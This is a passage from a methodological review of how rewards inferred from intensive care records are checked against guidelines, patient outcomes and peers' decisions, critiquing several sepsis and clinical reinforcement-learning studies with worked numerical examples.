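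By their own descriptions, the linear reward changes in the wrong direction for 10 of the 16 measurements they discuss. They suggest that a straight line cannot fit a curved relationship, so the model compensates by reversing the signs of related measurements. They describe the curved reward's high values for a systolic pressure near 200 and for low blood oxygen as artefacts.

Chang and colleagues also found that the linear reward's policy gave only fluids, while the curved reward's policy gave both fluids and vasopressors, but at higher doses than the clinicians did. If the 74.8% match rate describes the same policy that never gave a vasopressor, clinicians gave one in at most 25.2% of the test decisions, because every such decision counts as a mismatch. Plotting how often each policy gives each treatment requires no guideline, and it revealed a failure that action matching had missed.

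Chang and colleagues think the curved policy's doses may be high because their transition model predicts little change at lower doses. The missing dose penalty could also be a cause.

### Reading one curve at a time

Some of the wrong signs may be less wrong than they look, because the 29 measurements overlap. Mean arterial pressure is roughly a third of systolic pressure (the peak of each heartbeat) plus two thirds of diastolic pressure (the trough), and the reward includes all three. Take a linear reward with an invented weight of 3 on mean pressure and −0.5 on systolic pressure. With *S* for systolic and *D* for diastolic pressure, the two terms add up to

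*3 × (S + 2D)/3 − 0.5S = 0.5S + 2D*

A higher systolic pressure still receives a higher reward, despite the negative weight. Chang and colleagues read the linear reward's systolic slope as meaning that lower blood pressure is better, but that also depends on the other two slopes. The linear reward's policy uses no vasopressors, which does suggest that the three slopes together gave too little reward for raising pressure.

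The same overlap makes one fault in the curved reward less serious. A patient with a systolic pressure of 200 has a mean pressure of 100 or less only if the diastolic pressure is 50 or less, which is unusual. So the curve for mean pressure, which falls after 100, would normally penalise a patient whom the systolic curve rewards. A fairer test would change all three pressures together, as a vasopressor does, and add up the changes in reward.

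For measurements that the treatments barely affect, the records may not determine the reward's sign. If neither fluids nor vasopressors ever changed a patient's bilirubin (a measure of liver function), any reward for bilirubin would add the same amount to the value of all 16 treatment combinations, so clinicians' choices would stay the same. The linear reward's wrong sign for bilirubin then wouldn't affect its predictions, and the curved reward's right sign wouldn't be evidence about clinicians' goals, since it couldn't have come from their decisions.

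It could have come from flaws in the neural network that predicts the next measurements, since the discriminator can learn to detect them. If the predictions rarely include extreme values, an extreme value marks a step as real and earns a higher reward. This may partly explain why the curved reward favours low blood oxygen and a heart rate of 20.

Researchers could test for this by having the network predict what followed the treatments clinicians gave, then training a discriminator to distinguish those predictions from the real measurements. The treatments would be identical in both sets, so any inferred reward would come from prediction errors. If that reward's curves also resembled the normal ranges, the original agreement would mean very little.

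### Where the accuracy came from

When Chang and colleagues trained the curved reward without a behaviour-cloning penalty, the match rate fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Choosing among the 16 combinations at random would give a match rate of about 6%.

The penalty ties the policy to a behaviour clone that they train beforehand. During policy training, they add this quantity to the loss that the policy tries to minimise:

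*λ × Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / clone(a|s)]*

The sum over all treatments *a* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the policy and the clone assign the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. If the clone gives a drug with 90% probability and the policy gives it with 50% probability, the sum is 0.51. The multiplier λ starts at 10 and falls steadily to zero halfway through training. After that, training no longer penalizes the policy for differing from the clone, but by then the policy has learned to imitate clinicians.

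The clone matches 72.0% of decisions without any reward, so the reward can account for at most the remaining 2.7 points. Even that is doubtful, because the linear reward gained 2.8 points over the clone with many of its signs reversed, and the neural network gained 2.4. When such different rewards produce similar improvements, the cause is probably something they share, such as how the policy trains or when training stops. Chang and colleagues warn that the penalty and early stopping can produce good accuracy on their own.

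A simple control would be to repeat the training with a random reward, keeping the same penalty and stopping rule. If the resulting policy also matched about 74% of decisions, the match rate would not be evidence for the inferred reward.

The fall to 12.9% doesn't prove that the curved reward is wrong. The reward and the policy train together, so removing the penalty changes both. The optimiser may also have failed to find the best policy for a reasonable reward, which is a common problem when learning from fixed records. Researchers could test this by freezing the finished reward and training new policies on it without the clone, much as Gleave and colleagues retrained policies in their task with a wall. If the new policies treated patients as clinicians did, the reward would be at least partly responsible for the match.

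The match rate depends little on the reward that people read. The same experiments also found that removing the shaping term lowered the match rate only from 74.7% to 74.5%, although removing it could change the graphs a great deal.

### Ranges from patient websites

The normal ranges are a weaker standard than the word "guideline" suggests. Chang and colleagues took most of them from pages for the general public, including Healthline, WebMD, Wikipedia, the Mayo Clinic and the Cleveland Clinic. Some of the limits are odd. For example, their range for potassium starts at 2.5, which a doctor would regard as a severe deficiency, while normal values start at about 3.5.

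The comparison for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably contains a more serious mistake. The curved reward drops sharply at around 8, and Chang and colleagues count this as agreement with a normal range of 2.1 to 8.5. But that range is in millimoles per litre. American hospitals usually report the test in milligrams per decilitre, in which the same range is about 6 to 24. If the Boston data were still in the American unit, the reward starts to fall near the bottom of the normal range and only appears to agree with the guideline because the units differ.

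The limit of 400 for urine output has a similar problem, because it is a daily volume in millilitres, or about 33 ml per two-hour step if spread evenly over the day. Chang and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and a clinical reviewer might have caught these problems. The problems don't affect the comparisons for lactate or consciousness, where the linear reward is plainly the wrong way round.

### A normal range is not a treatment goal

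Even correct ranges would describe a healthy patient, not what a clinician hopes to achieve with a particular treatment. The curved reward falls sharply when a patient breathes air with more than 50% oxygen. Chang and colleagues count this as agreement, since too much oxygen is toxic. But staff set that percentage, and neither fluids nor vasopressors change it, so it can hardly be the reason for giving either treatment.

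Treatment targets can also lie outside the normal range. The normal range for mean arterial pressure starts at 70, above the sepsis targets of 65 in general and 60 to 65 for older patients. A reward that peaked at 62 for an 80-year-old would follow the treatment guideline but fail the comparison with the normal range.

The curved reward starts to rise at 65, which matches the usual target. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's table, based on the same database and the same two treatments, had a lower cut-off near 47. Most intensivists would find 65 more plausible. But the two studies used different patients, step lengths and forms of reward. Agreement with the target is also not evidence that the Boston clinicians were aiming for it.

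### How often clinicians follow guidelines

A reward that agrees with a guideline is more likely to describe clinicians' goals if those clinicians follow the guideline, but they often don't. *Usability of a Machine-Learning Clinical Order Recommender System Interface* (Kumar, Chiang and colleagues, 2020) cites overall guideline compliance rates between 20% and 80%.

The rate also varies between hospitals and over time. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* reports that in 38% of cases, clinicians initially departed from the guideline for setting ventilators to do less damage to the lungs. The figure ranged from 22% to 59% across sites. *Effects of a Guideline-Informed Clinical Decision Support System Intervention* reports that around 90% of high-risk chemotherapy patients received a drug that raises white blood cell counts as recommended, compared with 18% to 58% in earlier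 studies.

A reward that fully endorsed the chemotherapy guideline would therefore be a plausible account of the recent prescribing. The same reward would be suspicious if it were inferred from a clinic where only 18% of high-risk patients received the drug. It might describe well what those doctors should have wanted, but then its agreement with the guideline would be evidence of desirability, not fidelity.

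Even high compliance with a guideline does not show why doctors comply. Manski (2017), in *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement*, points out that insurers may refuse to pay for care that departs from a guideline, and that doctors can cite compliance in their defence if a patient sues. If a doctor prescribes partly for these reasons, a reward based on blood tests cannot represent them, and the method would attribute the whole decision to concern about the blood tests.

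Disagreement with a guideline is just as hard to interpret. It may reflect what clinicians want, or something may have prevented them from doing what they wanted. *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* (Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues, 2024) examines a protocol for getting patients off ventilators. A nurse stops the sedation to see whether the patient tolerates being awake, and a respiratory therapist then tests whether the patient can breathe without support. In trials, the protocol shortened time on the ventilator and reduced deaths, but often fewer than half of eligible patients receive the two tests.

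Yildirim and colleagues spent over 40 hours observing three intensive care units, interviewed 17 staff and ran four workshops. They found that staff were unsure which patients qualified, when the therapist would arrive, whether the physician wanted the tests done and even which drugs counted as sedatives, so they turned to tasks they were surer about and missed the time of day when the tests were practical. Disagreement with the protocol was not a substantial barrier.

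An inverse reinforcement learning method would treat this as a preference. If staff tested 45% of eligible patients, a Boltzmann model with α = 5 would assign testing a reward 0.04 lower than not testing. The negative sign would conflict with the guideline. It would correctly reflect that staff tested fewer than half of eligible patients, but it would misrepresent their opinion of the tests. A hospital that believed the result might try to persuade staff of the protocol's benefits, when a list of eligible patients and a fixed time for the therapist's visit would probably help more.

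### Circular comparisons

The comparison also provides weaker evidence if guidelines helped shape the reward. Some terms in the ventilator reward came from a hospital's extubation guidelines, so its agreement with them on those terms is to be expected.

Chang and colleagues let the data determine the shape of each curve, which is much better. But they chose curves because clinicians usually want to keep measurements within a normal range, which a straight line can't express. So the linear reward was certain to do badly on temperature, potassium and blood oxygen, whatever the records contained. Lactate and consciousness are a fairer test, because a straight line could have sloped in the right direction for them.

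Circularity can also come from choosing between versions of a model. Chang and colleagues write that one way of rescaling the measurements gave "more meaningful results" than another. They may only have meant that it handled extreme values better, which they mention elsewhere. But if they meant that the results were closer to clinical expectations, then choosing that rescaling partly produced the agreement with guidelines.

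Choosing among versions of a method by how well they match the guidelines can greatly inflate the apparent agreement. A method that guessed the direction of each of 16 measurements by coin toss would get at least 12 right 3.8% of the time. A researcher who tried ten independent versions and published the one that matched best would have a 32% chance of reporting at least 12. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the version that gives the highest probability to held-out decisions, and only then comparing it with the guidelines.

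Using the validated reward to audit clinicians can also be circular. Chang and colleagues say that clinicians may want to know whether their behaviour matches their intended goals, and Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest a similar kind of audit. If researchers have discarded every reward that conflicts with guidelines, the one that remains will tend to make clinicians look compliant, so an audit needs a reward that was not selected for agreeing with guidelines.

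### Where guideline and habit differ

Decisions where the guideline recommends one treatment and clinicians usually choose another are the most useful for this purpose. In an invented example, a guideline recommends a vasopressor whenever mean pressure is below 65, but doctors on one unit usually wait until it falls below 60. Researchers have two candidate rewards, one for each rule, and 1,000 recorded hours. The two rules agree in 800 of those hours, and the doctors follow them 90% of the time. In the other 200, pressure is between 60 and 65, and the doctors give the drug 30% of the time.

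| Reward | Match, all hours | Match, pressure 60 to 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the guideline (65) | 78% | 30% |
| Follows local habit (60) | 86% | 70% |

Choosing between the two rewards by comparing them with the guideline would select the one that describes these doctors less well. The rewards' match rates differ by 40 points on the 200 disputed hours, but by only 8 points overall. The doctors might still be aiming for 65 and reaching the bedside late, as the ventilator study gives reason to suspect, so someone should also ask them.

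Another test would be to infer a separate reward for each hospital in a study like the one on lung-protective ventilation, where departures from the guideline ranged from 22% to 59%. Rewards from hospitals that follow the guideline less should match it less closely. If all the rewards match it equally well, the match probably comes from the choice of measurements or the form of the reward rather than from clinicians' decisions.

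None of the reward-inference studies discussed so far makes either comparison. Jeong and colleagues assembled sepsis records that span a change in guidelines, but have yet to infer a reward from them. Research on anticoagulants comes closer to separating the influence of guidelines from that of habit, though it doesn't infer a reward either. These drugs prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but they also cause bleeding. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) combined records of physicians' prescriptions and guideline use with estimates from eight randomised trials of how much each kind of patient benefits. Physicians followed the guideline's recommendations more closely after adopting it, but still far from perfectly.

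This would be a good setting for testing an inferred reward. The trials give a far better estimate of the drug's effects than hospital records can, and the reward needs only two main weights, one on strokes and one on bleeds. Researchers could infer the weights from the decisions a physician made before adopting the guideline, then combine them with the trial estimates to predict the physician's later decisions. These predictions should be accurate if the guideline only corrected the physician's beliefs about the risks. If the predictions failed, the guideline might have changed what the physician was aiming for, or the inferred weights might have been wrong.

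## Intensive care records: checking against patient outcomes and peers' decisions

Hospital records show how each patient fared and how other clinicians treated similar patients, so researchers can check an inferred reward against both. Outcomes are evidence about whether pursuing the reward would help patients. Other clinicians' decisions show which choices were unusual, though an unusual choice may still be the right one.

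### Scoring whole stays from discharge summaries

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan and colleagues learned a reward for treating sepsis from discharge summaries, the accounts clinicians write at the end of a hospital stay. This is not inverse reinforcement learning from decisions, because the reward comes from the narratives and not from clinicians' treatment choices. But researchers could apply the same outcome checks to a reward inferred from decisions.

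The data covered 25,370 MIMIC-IV stays, in four-hour steps over at most 72 hours. A large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the stay:

- 1: sudden or early death, possibly avoidable
- 2: death after a long or irreversible decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting problems, or close to the end of life
- 4: survival with partial recovery
- 5: survival with good recovery

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed 74% of the time, so the model can probably score a summary about as well as a clinician. But the person who wrote the summary already knew how the stay had ended, so the score is weak evidence of what anyone was aiming for during the stay.

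Tan and colleagues then paired stays with different scores and trained a neural network to give the better stay a higher total reward. They started from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons:

*P(stay i is better than stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))*

Here *R* is the sum of the rewards for every step of a stay. Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training also required a wider gap in total reward when the scores were further apart. Each pair's weight was the difference between its scores multiplied by both summaries' relevance to sepsis care, which the language model rated from 0 to 1. A pair with scores of 5 and 2 and relevance ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. A pair with scores of 5 and 4 and ratings of 0.5 each has a weight of 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

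On test patients, the rank correlation between the average reward and the narrative score was 0.63, which shows that the network learned much of what the scores contained. The table gives rank correlations between total reward and three outcomes, with a reward based only on survival for comparison. Organ-support-free days are days in the first week when the patient was alive and not on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis.

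| Outcome | Narrative reward, Boston | Survival reward, Boston | Narrative reward, Amsterdam | Survival reward, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ-support-free days | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Time until shock resolved | −0.22 | −0.08 | −0.36 | −0.27 |
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.69 | −0.76 |

The Amsterdam figures come from 4,404 patients. Tan and colleagues trained a second version of the reward on variables that both hospitals record, then applied it in Amsterdam without further training. When they retrained the reward after shuffling the scores among patients, its correlations with outcomes in Boston fell to 0.12 or less, so the training procedure alone doesn't produce the agreement.

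Some of the agreement is by design, because a score of 1 or 2 means that the patient died. Severity also contributes, because patients who arrive less ill have better measurements throughout and are more likely to survive. Almost any reward that rises with health will therefore correlate with survival.

These correlations can also depend on parts of a reward that don't affect treatment. On the two-state ward, shaping lowers the long-run total by 2 for every patient who starts with low pressure and leaves the other totals unchanged. Patients who start with low pressure presumably die more often, so the shaped reward could correlate better with survival than the true reward, even though both lead to the same decisions. Comparing only patients who started in the same condition would avoid this problem.

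### Closeness to a policy

Tan and colleagues also derived a policy from each reward and measured the average difference between clinicians' doses and the policy's doses over a stay. They then estimated how outcomes changed as that difference grew by one standard deviation, adjusting for age, other illnesses and several measures of severity at the start.

| Change per standard deviation of distance | Narrative policy | Survival policy | Random policy |
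|---|---|---|---|
| Organ-support-free days, Boston | −0.84 | −0.62 | +0.21 |
| Organ-support-free days, Amsterdam | −0.59 | −0.52 | +0.04 |
| Hours until shock resolved, Boston | +7.8 | +5.1 | −4.2 |
| Hours until shock resolved, Amsterdam | +5.6 | +4.4 | −3.3 |
| Odds of death, Boston | × 1.62 | × 1.65 | × 0.99 |
| Odds of death, Amsterdam | × 1.72 | × 1.79 | × 1.27 |

Patients whose doses were closer to the narrative policy came off organ support sooner and were less likely to die. The narrative policy had a stronger association with recovery than the survival policy did, and about the same association with death.

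The random policy's results are a reason not to read much into this. The policy chooses doses without regard to the patient, yet in Boston shock resolved about four hours sooner for each standard deviation further treatment was from it. Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, but four hours is more than half the narrative policy's figure.

A likely explanation is that distance from a policy partly measures dose. The random policy picks each of five dose levels, numbered 0 to 4, equally often. A clinician who gives none of a drug is on average 2 levels away from the random policy's dose, while one who gives the middle dose is 1.2 levels away. The treatment of patients who needed no drug is therefore far from the random policy, and these patients also recover sooner. Adjusting for severity at the start does not account for patients who got worse later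 and needed more treatment.

Another problem with the recovery outcomes is that their definitions include treatment. Tan and colleagues count a patient on a vasopressor as still in shock, even if blood pressure is normal, and don't count any day on a vasopressor as free of organ support. A patient's distance from a policy that never gives vasopressors is the dose the patient received, so patients further from that policy would tend to have longer shock and fewer support-free days even if the drug did them no harm. The narrative policy's advantage on these two outcomes could therefore partly reflect a preference for lower doses. The definition of death doesn't include treatment, and the narrative policy had no advantage over the survival policy on that outcome.

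### Estimating how a new policy would have done

Off-policy evaluation takes a more direct approach. It estimates from old records what would have happened to patients under a new policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain the most common method, importance sampling. Each patient receives a weight, which is the product over all decisions of

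*probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy / its probability under the clinicians' policy*

The estimate is a weighted average of the patients' outcomes. A patient gets more weight if the new policy would often have made the same decisions as that patient's clinicians.

Suppose 1,000 patients have low blood pressure for three hours. Clinicians give the drug in 90% of those hours, and the new policy would give it in 10%. Each hour on the drug multiplies a patient's importance weight by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each hour of waiting multiplies it by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

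| Treatment over three hours | Patients | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug every hour | 729 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Drug twice, wait once | 243 | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| Drug once, wait twice | 27 | 9 | 24.3% |
| Wait every hour | 1 | 729 | 72.9% |

One patient accounts for almost three quarters of the weight in the estimate. Assuming 80% of the patients in each of the other rows survive, the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 95% if that patient lives and 22% if the patient dies.

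The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. Here it is 1.9 out of 1,000.

Real studies have the same problem. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 for a random sepsis policy, and cites earlier work with 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. Long stays make the problem worse. A policy that matched 74.7% of decisions, as Chang and colleagues' curved reward did, would match all 36 decisions in a 72-hour stay for about one in 36,000 patients if matches were independent, and their study had only 9,404 stays. Matches tend to cluster in the same patients, so full matches would be more common than this. But if a policy always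 picks a single treatment at each decision, a patient whose clinicians departed from it even once provides no information about it.

The patients with substantial weight in the estimate may also be unrepresentative. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that a policy of never treating critical patients could score very well. Clinicians almost always treat such patients, so those who died after treatment get weights near zero and their deaths barely affect the estimate. The developers of the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment algorithm, replied to similar criticism in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They accept that records provide little evidence where their policy differs from the clinicians', but see no indication that their policy favours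 the least sick patients.

Gottesman and colleagues tried several estimators of a treatment policy's value on 19,275 sepsis patients, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. The unweighted estimates varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of values. A more stable version gave fairly similar median values for a learned policy, the clinicians' policy, random treatment and no treatment. An estimate from a learned model of patients was far less variable, but it was about 70, which is higher than the value of about 50 that a policy would have if nobody died under it.

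### Sicker patients and changing rewards

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids importance weights. It works like the fitted Q-iteration in the ventilator study, except that it estimates the value of one fixed policy instead of searching for the best one. It can use data from every patient, but its estimates can still mix the effect of treatment with the effect of how ill patients were to begin with.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how this can happen, using data on 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The treatments were drugs that prevent clots, and the main outcome was disability three months later. Importance sampling was useless even with only two decisions per patient, because the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients. Under one plausible reward, fitted Q-evaluation gave the new policy an advantage of 0.0101 over doctors (*p* = 0.0002).

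But disability at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee trained a model to predict the outcome from the patient's condition before treatment and subtracted that prediction from the reward. After a similar correction for early deterioration, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (*p* = 0.29). The correction can also remove some real benefit, but Rhee puts that loss at no more than about 27%, well short of the 75% by which the estimate fell. A similar correction would be worth trying on the correlations in Tan and colleagues' study.

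The estimate also depends on the reward used to score the policy. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained policies for ventilator settings on 1,118 Covid-19 admissions. The reward combined short-term measures of breathing with final outcomes such as death and length of stay. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well at first, but 44% of those did poorly when the researchers changed the balance between the two parts.

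This matters for an inferred reward because scoring a policy by the same reward it was optimised for mostly tests the optimiser, as it did in the heparin study. Tan and colleagues avoided off-policy evaluation partly because their policies came from different rewards, and scores under different rewards can't be compared. They could still have scored every policy on survival alone. The more serious obstacle would have been finding enough patients whose treatment resembled each policy.

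### Discarding decisions that departed from the consensus

Inferred rewards can also be wrong because some of the recorded decisions were poor. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to find those decisions by comparing clinicians with their peers. They used MIMIC-IV records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and grouped patients' conditions into 200 states for each disease. The method had three stages:

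1. Infer a reward from all the patients' treatment, using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which makes the same assumption about whole courses of treatment as the adversarial method.
2. For each decision, calculate the expected reward of the patient's next state under the treatment given and under the best available treatment. Average the shortfall over the stay, and discard the half of the patients with the largest shortfalls.
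3. Infer a new reward from the remaining patients.

If three decisions about a patient had shortfalls of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, the patient's average would be 0.2. The calculation covers only one step ahead, so a treatment that makes a patient briefly worse before helping would count as a mistake. Bovenzi and colleagues discard whole stays because they expect a stay with a few identifiable mistakes to contain others that the model did not detect.

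The effects differed by disease. For low blood pressure, rewards rose in most of the states where they changed (*p* = 0.001). For sepsis, increases and decreases were more evenly split, and the rewards varied a lot between the two stages.

Bovenzi and colleagues say that pruning brought the highest-reward states closer to normal health, but their figures for low blood pressure don't support this. In the 25 highest-reward states, average heart rate rose from 79 to 81 and lactate rose from 1.95 to 1.98. When they kept only 20% of patients, heart rate in the highest-reward states rose from 77 to 103. In sepsis, patients in all of the highest-reward states after pruning were on pure oxygen, which clinicians usually reserve for very sick patients. That may be an artefact of how the researchers filled in missing readings.

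The pruning removed something systematic. It doubled the average level of one liver enzyme in the worst low-pressure states, from 400 to 813, whereas discarding half the patients at random barely changed it. Bovenzi and colleagues also argue that the two rewards can't be equivalent versions of one objective, because the two lead to different treatment recommendations. That is a good argument that the reward changed, but it doesn't show whether the new one is better.

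### When the majority sets the standard

The first reward comes from what most clinicians did, so clinicians who did something else tend to score badly under it. Suppose 70 of 100 clinicians wait in some state and 30 give a drug. With α = 5, a Boltzmann model gives waiting a reward 0.17 higher than treating. If pruning then removes 20 of the 30 who treated, the difference rises to 0.39 in the second model. The apparent preference for waiting more than doubles without any new evidence about whether waiting is better.

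Pruning is reasonable if mistakes are scattered, since most clinicians will then be right about any given decision. It goes wrong if most clinicians share a mistake. For example, if most overestimated a drug's bleeding risk, pruning would discard the clinicians who estimated it correctly. It would also discard good decisions that depended on something missing from the data. The sepsis states appear to use only five measurements, so a clinician who gave an unusual treatment because of a patient's kidney function would look inconsistent.

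Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate first model could discard the wrong patients. They suggest running it from several random starting points and discarding only patients who consistently score badly, or discarding fewer patients in each round. Neither these changes nor repeated runs of the readable reward table would remove a mistake that most clinicians share.

In their one check against information from outside the model, they tested whether the discarded patients had died in hospital more often. They found no significant association for low blood pressure (*p* = 0.29) or sepsis (*p* = 0.51), so the deaths provide no evidence that the discarded care was worse. Bovenzi and colleagues reply that death is a crude measure and suggest looking at how soon vital signs returned to normal. Even a clear difference in deaths would have been hard to interpret, because the discarded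 patients may have been sicker.

They also report that stays with larger shortfalls tended to end in states with lower rewards. But those rewards come from the inferred model, so the pattern is not independent evidence that the patients did worse. For low blood pressure, the pattern levelled off after the worst 20% of patients, which gives little support for discarding 50%.

The comparison between patient groups has the same weakness. Pruning removed similar shares of most groups, but among patients with low blood pressure, the average shortfall afterwards was 0.0098 larger for Black patients than for White patients (*p* = 0.026) and 0.0138 larger for single patients than for married ones. Both gaps are small, since rewards in this model run from −1 to 1. There were no significant differences among patients with sepsis, although the paper's introduction reports the differences for sepsis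 instead of low blood pressure.

Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that Black patients would benefit more from the consensus treatment. Unequal care is a plausible explanation for these patients' larger shortfall and is worth investigating. But about 86% of the patients with low blood pressure were White, so the consensus mostly describes how clinicians treat White patients. If another group more often had a condition that called for different treatment, good care for that group would also produce a larger shortfall. A better test of whether the consensus treatment helps would compare recovery between patients with the same condition who did and did not receive it.

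### Evidence of benefit is not evidence of intent

A precise, unbiased estimate that patients would do better under an inferred reward's policy would be strong evidence of desirability, but it would not establish fidelity and could even favour the wrong reward. In the earlier bleeding example, suppose clinicians put a weight of 50 on a bleed, and patients would do better if more of them received the drug. A method that wrongly inferred a weight of 10 would produce a policy that prescribes the drug, and patients would do better under it than under the policy from the correct weight.

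A faithful reward can also fail an outcome check. Clinicians sometimes stop treatment because a dying patient's family asks them to, and a reward that captured this goal would score poorly when checked against survival. Tan and colleagues score patients by where they went after hospital, and they give discharge to a hospice a 0, the same as death, even if the patient wanted hospice care.

Outcomes are some evidence of fidelity if we assume that clinicians are competent and want their patients to live. A reward that rises as patients approach death would then be suspicious. Comparing total reward with survival could have raised doubts about Chang and colleagues' linear reward, which rose with lactate and fell as patients became more alert. This comparison would be much less useful for choosing between two sensible rewards that balance blood pressure and drug exposure differently.

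Many researchers would reply that a reward meant to guide treatment should be judged by outcomes. A hospital has little reason to reproduce the goals of Boston clinicians from a decade ago if another objective keeps more patients alive. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *MEDR*. They had a language model write candidate rewards, chose among them partly by how well they tracked survival and organ failure, and treated those outcomes as the ground truth. This standard is sensible for guiding treatment, where fidelity to the clinicians' goals is at most a means to better outcomes.

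If outcomes were the only standard, researchers could write them into the reward directly instead of inferring it from clinicians' decisions. The usual reason for inferring it is that outcomes conflict and someone has to weigh them. For example, a hospital might have to decide how many extra days on a ventilator are worth a slightly better chance of survival, and that number can't be calculated from survival figures alone. Clinicians' decisions might help to estimate it, but only if the inferred reward represents the trade-off the clinicians were making.
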